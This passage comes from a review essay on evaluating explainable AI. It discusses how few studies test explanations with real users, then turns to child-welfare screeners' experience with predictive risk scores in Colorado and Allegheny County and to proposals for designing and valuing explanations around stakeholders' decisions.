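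Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers that test explanations with users to only 7%. That figure may still be too low. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five did such testing.

A second objection is that many of the 18,254 papers never claimed to help lay people. A chemist, for example, may use SHAP to find out which property of a molecule matters and then check the finding in a laboratory. Suh and colleagues accept that such work needs no user study. They believe it makes up a small minority of the papers, but they haven't counted. Methods meant for engineers still need to be tested on engineers, because the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied misread plots that their own profession uses.

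The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether the system was explainable, or compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a more useful distinction than tested or untested in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They describe three levels of evaluation:

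- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the intended users doing their real task, like the inspectors at Siemens.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that ordinary people can do, such as finding the exit of a maze.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a property of the explanation instead, such as its length.

The first level takes the most resources and the third the fewest. Doshi-Velez and Kim see a place for all three, but a calculated property is informative only if there is already evidence that it matters to people. Some organisations interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues compared methods by completeness or sensitivity, which are third-level measures, without evidence that these properties mattered to the people receiving their explanations. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* notes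 that experiments often test general users on decisions that would require expertise in practice, which is a weakness of the second level.

### What the averages leave out

Haag's average covers only how accurately people make decisions with an AI's advice, so it doesn't show whether explanations help a refused applicant contest a decision or an engineer find a fault. Haag also excluded 19 articles in which people did not see explanations during the task. Some of these gave explanations afterwards to help people with later cases, and explanations could teach people to make better decisions even if they do little for the current one.

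The pooled average also leaves out trust and effort. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explanations. Some found that explanations increased trust, while others found that explanations slowed people down or required more mental effort.

There is also little evidence about real workplaces. The 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mostly measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of 34 studies of medical images found better diagnoses, but this count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

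Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. If explanations raise half of the participants' scores by six points and lower the other half's by four, the average gain is one point, the same as if everyone had gained one. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, some dermatologists improved with explanations and others got worse. To find out who benefits, researchers need to test the same people with and without explanations, but Haag had to exclude such experiments because people may improve through practice.

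## Calls to centre stakeholders, and explanations designed with their users

If the same explanation helps some people and hinders others, designers could start by asking the people who will receive it what they need. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Sibyl* with American social workers who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The social workers found the resulting explanation helpful in nine cases out of ten, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions.

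### A year with child-welfare screeners

Teachers, doctors and relatives who suspect a child is in danger can report it to a hotline, and screeners then decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In the Colorado county where Zytek and colleagues worked, teams of screeners spent five to ten minutes on each report. The county was introducing a model that used 461 inputs, such as the child's age and earlier reports about the family, to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Screeners received the prediction as a score from 1 to 20.

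Nineteen screeners and supervisors worked with the researchers over a year. The researchers first watched them work for two days without the model, and noticed that the teams spent much of their time weighing what they called risk and protective factors. Three teams then each went through seven to nine past reports with the model's score but no explanation. They tended to ignore the score when they disagreed with it, and they weren't sure what it predicted. One team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

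Zytek and colleagues drew up five kinds of explanation and asked the screeners about them. They then tested four of these on 12 data or social scientists with no child welfare experience, made some improvements, and tested them on 13 screeners. Each participant decided up to seven cases and ticked every explanation that had helped.

| Explanation | Screeners' first reaction | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to scientists |
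| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much each factor moved this score (SHAP) | The most interesting | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% of cases |
| How the score would change if factors were different | People might take it for advice or for real causes | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| What past children with the same score had in common | Too much to read during a decision | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Which factors matter most across the model | Too much to read during a decision | Never | Never |
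| Similar past cases and what happened | Could bias decisions | Not tested | Not tested |

The preference for SHAP is less informative than it looks because the SHAP table opened first. The scientists also liked it about as much as the screeners did, so the researchers would probably have chosen it without asking any screeners.

The screeners also objected to using similar past cases as explanations, because their profession discourages deciding one family's case by another's, a practice that can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They wanted the explanation to use their own vocabulary and to list risk and protective factors side by side, as they did themselves.

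The tests led to further changes. The first version listed more than 400 factors, many of which hardly affected the score. The final version shows ten unless the user asks for more. The wording also changed, so that "Child has siblings: false" became "Child does not have siblings". The team later built this kind of rewording into general software, which *Pyreal* (2023) describes.

Some factors made no sense to participants, however they were worded. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the score, and couldn't imagine how that would protect a child. The model was a regression, a weighted sum like the bank's formula and the kind of readable model Rudin recommends, but people who can read the weights still need inputs that make sense to them.

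Screeners said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the scientists, who knew less about the work. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition, but a score that the team considers only when it agrees with them can't correct their mistakes.

The test could not show whether the explanations would help with this. To protect families' privacy, Zytek and colleagues combined real descriptions of reports with artificial data for the factors, so there were no true outcomes to compare the decisions with. Everyone also had access to the explanations, so no group had the score alone.

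### Workers who had to guess

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a similar score since 2016. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors. The county had published a good deal about the model but told its workers little, because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

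The workers tried to work out for themselves what affected the score. They bet on what the next score would be, and ran the model with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, such as that repeated reports raise the score. They were only partly right that more people in a case meant a higher score, because additional parents and alleged perpetrators raise it but additional children lower it. One screener still wondered whether the model counted dead relatives.

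Keeping the model secret did not entirely prevent what the county feared. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data, so as not to push the score up unfairly. Several workers thought they could use the score better if they knew more about it, and one suggested showing the three factors that influenced it most.

Such an explanation would not have removed the pressure to agree with the score. Supervisors who wanted to drop a case with a score of 18 or more had to justify it in writing, and staff discussed the number of these overrides at monthly meetings. Some workers admitted following the score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but a researcher then watched them change one because of a high score.

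Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues also discussed ten possible redesigns with 12 of these workers (*Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, 2022). Six of the eight shown a list of factors the score did and did not take into account found it helpful. All eight shown a version that let them add or remove factors expected it to help.

Screeners needed more than a list of factors, though. One factor read "This is the mother's fourth referral", and a screener immediately asked what the earlier reports had been about. Feuding families sometimes report each other repeatedly, so four reports can reflect four dangerous incidents or one quarrel. By reading the reports, screeners could judge for themselves whether the factor indicated danger. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

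Like the screeners in Colorado, several workers were uneasy about comparisons with similar past cases. Example-based explanations seem natural in theory, so researchers who consulted neither group could easily have built one and then found that its users objected to it on principle.

In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, the Centre for Social Data Analytics presents the Allegheny tool as an example of human-centred design and credits its successful deployment partly to the agency's leadership. The workers' accounts suggest that a tool can be described as human-centred even when most of its daily users know very little about how it works.

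### A score that helped without an explanation

The best evidence that the Allegheny score did not need an explanation to be useful comes from *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar score in a Colorado county. For 17 months, teams of screeners could see the score for some families but not for others, and Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records.

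Children whose families' scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with mistreatment, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. According to their notes, they talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and so left the teams more time for the new report, which was not among the model's inputs.

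The screeners received no reasons for individual scores. But unlike the workers in Allegheny, they knew what kinds of data went into the model and had practised on examples where following the score would have been a mistake. This general knowledge may have helped them more than a SHAP table for each child would have, but the trial had no group with explained scores to compare. Listing the factors behind each score could have helped further, or it could have drawn the discussion back to the family's past.

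### What designers should find out about people

*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study that had asked workers about their concerns and needs. It recommends participatory design, in which the people who will use or live with a system help to design it. Others have made similar demands for AI in general, but they disagree about what designers should ask.

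Markus Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what each group of stakeholders wants, which they call its desiderata. The screener may want a usable score, the parents a fair decision and the county someone it can hold accountable. An explanation should give people information, which should produce understanding, which should in turn help satisfy the desideratum. If an explanation fails, designers can look for the step that went wrong. For example, the parents might understand that repeated reports raised the score but still have no way to get a fairer decision.

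Suresh and colleagues start from what people know and what they are trying to do, because neither is clear from a job title. They distinguish formal knowledge from textbooks, instrumental knowledge of how to use tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the decision or the wider social setting. They describe people's aims separately, from long-term goals to immediate tasks. The screener and the mother might both want to show that the score of 19 is misleading. The screener knows the legal definition of neglect, and the mother knows why her former partner keeps calling. Both need to learn that the score was based largely on repeated reports, but the screener could use a link to the old reports, while the mother would need a way to reply.

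For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Vera Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers of AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users might ask, such as why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if something changed and what data it uses. A designer can find out which questions matter to a group of users and choose a method that answers them. In this case, a designer would answer "What if we left out the father's reports?" with a tool that recalculates the score, not a table of weights. The bank is probably the easiest of these proposals to use, though it draws more on designers' knowledge of users than on users themselves.

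Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, want designers to examine their own assumptions and the organisation in which people will use the system. In later work with others, they proposed showing users how other people had dealt with the AI's earlier advice, and why. The screener might then see that two colleagues had overridden high scores for this family because the reports concerned a custody dispute, which no information about the model would reveal. Seeing past decisions would also address the workers' worry about overriding the score too often, though it could encourage them to copy a colleague's mistake.

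In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, David Martens and colleagues argue that a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their existing picture of how something works, and that what fits depends on the person, the purpose and the situation. They list seven ways in which explanations go wrong. An explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked by the company, or it can reveal secrets. In their example of cherry-picking, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount, but leaves out that a man with the same data would have been approved.

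She might find this explanation clear and plausible, so asking her whether it met her needs would not uncover the problem. Judging an explanation by how well it fits the user's mental model is risky for the same reason. Colorado's screeners already trusted scores that agreed with their intuition, and an explanation designed to fit that intuition could make them more comfortable without making them more accurate.

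### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

In *Explanations Are a Means to an End* (2025), Jessica Hullman and colleagues treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves a particular decision, rather than by whether people like it. Their method requires a list of the possible actions and states of the world, and a number for how good or bad each outcome is.

Suppose a bank has refused 100 applicants, and a loan officer can check any applicant's records for mistakes. Each check costs £20, and correcting a mistaken refusal is worth £100 to the bank. The officer learns from the explanation whether the refusal was due to late payments or income.

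| What decided the refusal | Applicants | Mistaken refusals | Cost of checking them all | Value of the corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 40 | 12 | £800 | £1,200 |
| Income | 60 | 3 | £1,200 | £300 |

Without the explanation or any other information, the officer does best to check no one and break even, because checking everyone would cost £2,000 and bring in £1,500, a loss of £500. With the explanation, the officer can check only the first group and gain £400. Even the cleverest officer could not get more than this out of the explanation. If that maximum were zero, there would be no point in testing the explanation on people.

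Real officers may already have some idea of whom to check. If they gain £250 by looking through the files without an explanation, and know nothing relevant that the explanation leaves out, the explanation can add at most £150. The bank can then give the explanation to a random half of its officers. If they gain £300 on average and the others £250, the explanation adds £50 in practice, £100 less than it could. The bank should then work on presentation or training rather than look for a more informative explanation.

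Most of the experiments on decisions with AI advice measure only the last of these figures. An experiment that finds no benefit therefore can't show whether the explanation lacked useful information or people failed to use it. Hullman and colleagues' method can distinguish these cases.

It works less well when nobody knows the right answer or people dispute what counts as one. Removal from home within two years is an imperfect sign that a child was in danger, partly because the agency itself decides on removals. Someone also has to choose the numbers. If the bank gained only £50 from each corrected refusal, checking the first group would cost £800 and bring in £600, so the explanation would be worth nothing to the bank. It could still be worth a great deal to the 12 applicants in that group who should have got loans.

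### What people like and what helps them

Asking people which explanations they prefer may not show designers which ones help most. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that people's trust in an AI and their preference for it did not predict how well they performed the task with it. Tests of explanations often have people guess the AI's answer instead of doing the real task, but how well explanations helped people guess also did not predict how well they helped people make decisions.

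Much of the research that consults users measures only their opinions. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of a predicted deterioration. Most preferred SHAP, liked counterfactual explanations for suggesting what to do, and found simple rules too superficial. The study measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show which explanation would lead to better treatment.

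People can also be indifferent to a fault that matters. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses. In one scenario, two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, and only one named the vital sign that had triggered it. This did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate, but the scenarios included only correct alerts. Their view is reasonable for a nurse who will examine the patient anyway, but a developer checking the model would want to know which reason was true.

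Opinions about a whole system can be wrong as well. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* discusses discrepancies between the perceived and actual effects of predictive risk scores. Some of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed thought the Allegheny score tended to be higher for families from disadvantaged racial groups. Grimon and Mills cite two earlier studies in which racial gaps in agencies' interventions narrowed when workers had a score. The workers' impression and the studies' results can both be right, since workers don't have to follow the score, but interviews alone would have given a misleading impression of what happened to the gaps in interventions.

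The usual reply, which seems right, is that consulting people doesn't mean giving them whatever they like. The screeners were a poor guide to which explanation would improve their decisions, because they had no way of knowing. But they could reliably say what their work involved, which words they used and which comparisons their profession rejects. Designers can ask about these things and test what works in an experiment.

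### Whose needs count

Stakeholders can also want incompatible things. Allegheny's workers wanted to know how the score worked, while the county wanted to prevent manipulation. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, an applicant who learns that an income above $3,000 would have been enough gets useful advice, but the bank has revealed its threshold. Regulators may want formal documentation that a customer would find unreadable.

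Giving each group its own explanation solves part of this. A regulator can have the full documentation and the applicant a short letter, provided that both are faithful to the same model. Separate explanations don't help when one group wants information that another wants to withhold. The organisation that pays for the system will usually decide what to disclose. In the EU, under the GDPR, an authority or a court settles disputes about trade secrets, which is probably fairer than settling them in a design workshop run by the bank.

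Whom researchers consult also matters. Zytek et al. and Kawakami et al. consulted the people who used the scores, but not the parents and children affected by the decisions. Screeners wanted to see old reports to interpret a high score, whereas parents might have wanted to correct those reports or might have objected to the score altogether.

### The cost of asking

Consultation takes time that users often don't have. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that users in the Colorado project had little time for feedback and, without experience of machine learning, could find it hard to say which explanations would help. In medicine, Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies that used explanations. Almost half did not evaluate the explanations at all, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare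 professionals. Researchers often went without such feedback because of the time and cost.

Zytek and colleagues recommend working with go-betweens, whom they call "bridges". In child welfare, these were social scientists who understood both the model and the work. At a wind-farm operator, they are the analysts who pass warnings about worn brake pads to the maintenance engineers. Bridges have more time for several rounds of feedback and can try out an explanation before users see it. But they may guess wrong about what users need, so they can't replace users entirely.

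The team also wants to replace formal user studies with figures that the company already collects. It considered counting brake failures, but only about one happens each month. The most promising figure seemed to be the share of warnings that engineers investigate further. This measures reliance, so it would go up even if the explanations persuaded engineers to investigate false alarms. The team plans to compare the figures with those from earlier periods, which won't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's predictions. Randomly withholding the explanations for half of the warnings would separate the two without taking any more of the engineers' time.

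### Research that isn't for users

Some researchers study the inside of a model to learn how it works, as a biologist studies a cell, and they have no recipient to consult. If every project had to begin with a user's needs, nobody could study a mechanism before someone had a use for it, and many useful discoveries are made that way.

This is a good reason not to require every researcher to run user studies, but it doesn't justify presenting a method as a way to help doctors or engineers without testing it with them. Scientific work also needs faithful explanations, which a screener looking for the right old report doesn't need.

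Hullman and colleagues think their method can also cover research on models' inner workings, if researchers specify what they intend to do with an explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they scored auditing tools by whether each one helped an agent identify a model's hidden behaviour. The method cannot evaluate explanations that do not yet have a specified use.

### Explanations designed with and without users

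None of the studies of screeners and clinicians above tested whether explanations designed with users work better than explanations designed without them. Evidence that they do would strengthen the case for consulting users. Bhatt and colleagues' three steps for consulting stakeholders have not been tested this way either. The developers in Nahar and colleagues' experiments wrote poor explanations for clinics, which shows that designers need help, but not that consultation would have been enough.

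The test would not be hard to design. Using the same model throughout, screeners could judge past reports with the score alone, with a standard list of SHAP values, or with the table that Zytek and colleagues developed. Researchers would assign the versions at random and compare the decisions with what later happened to the children, using hospital records as Grimon and Mills did. The difference between the results with the SHAP list and those with the table would show what the year of consultation had added.

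The nearest evidence is Buçinca and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which people learned more from exercise advice that addressed the choice they were likely to make. The researchers predicted that choice from what laypeople recommended on their own, and did not ask anyone what kind of explanation they wanted.
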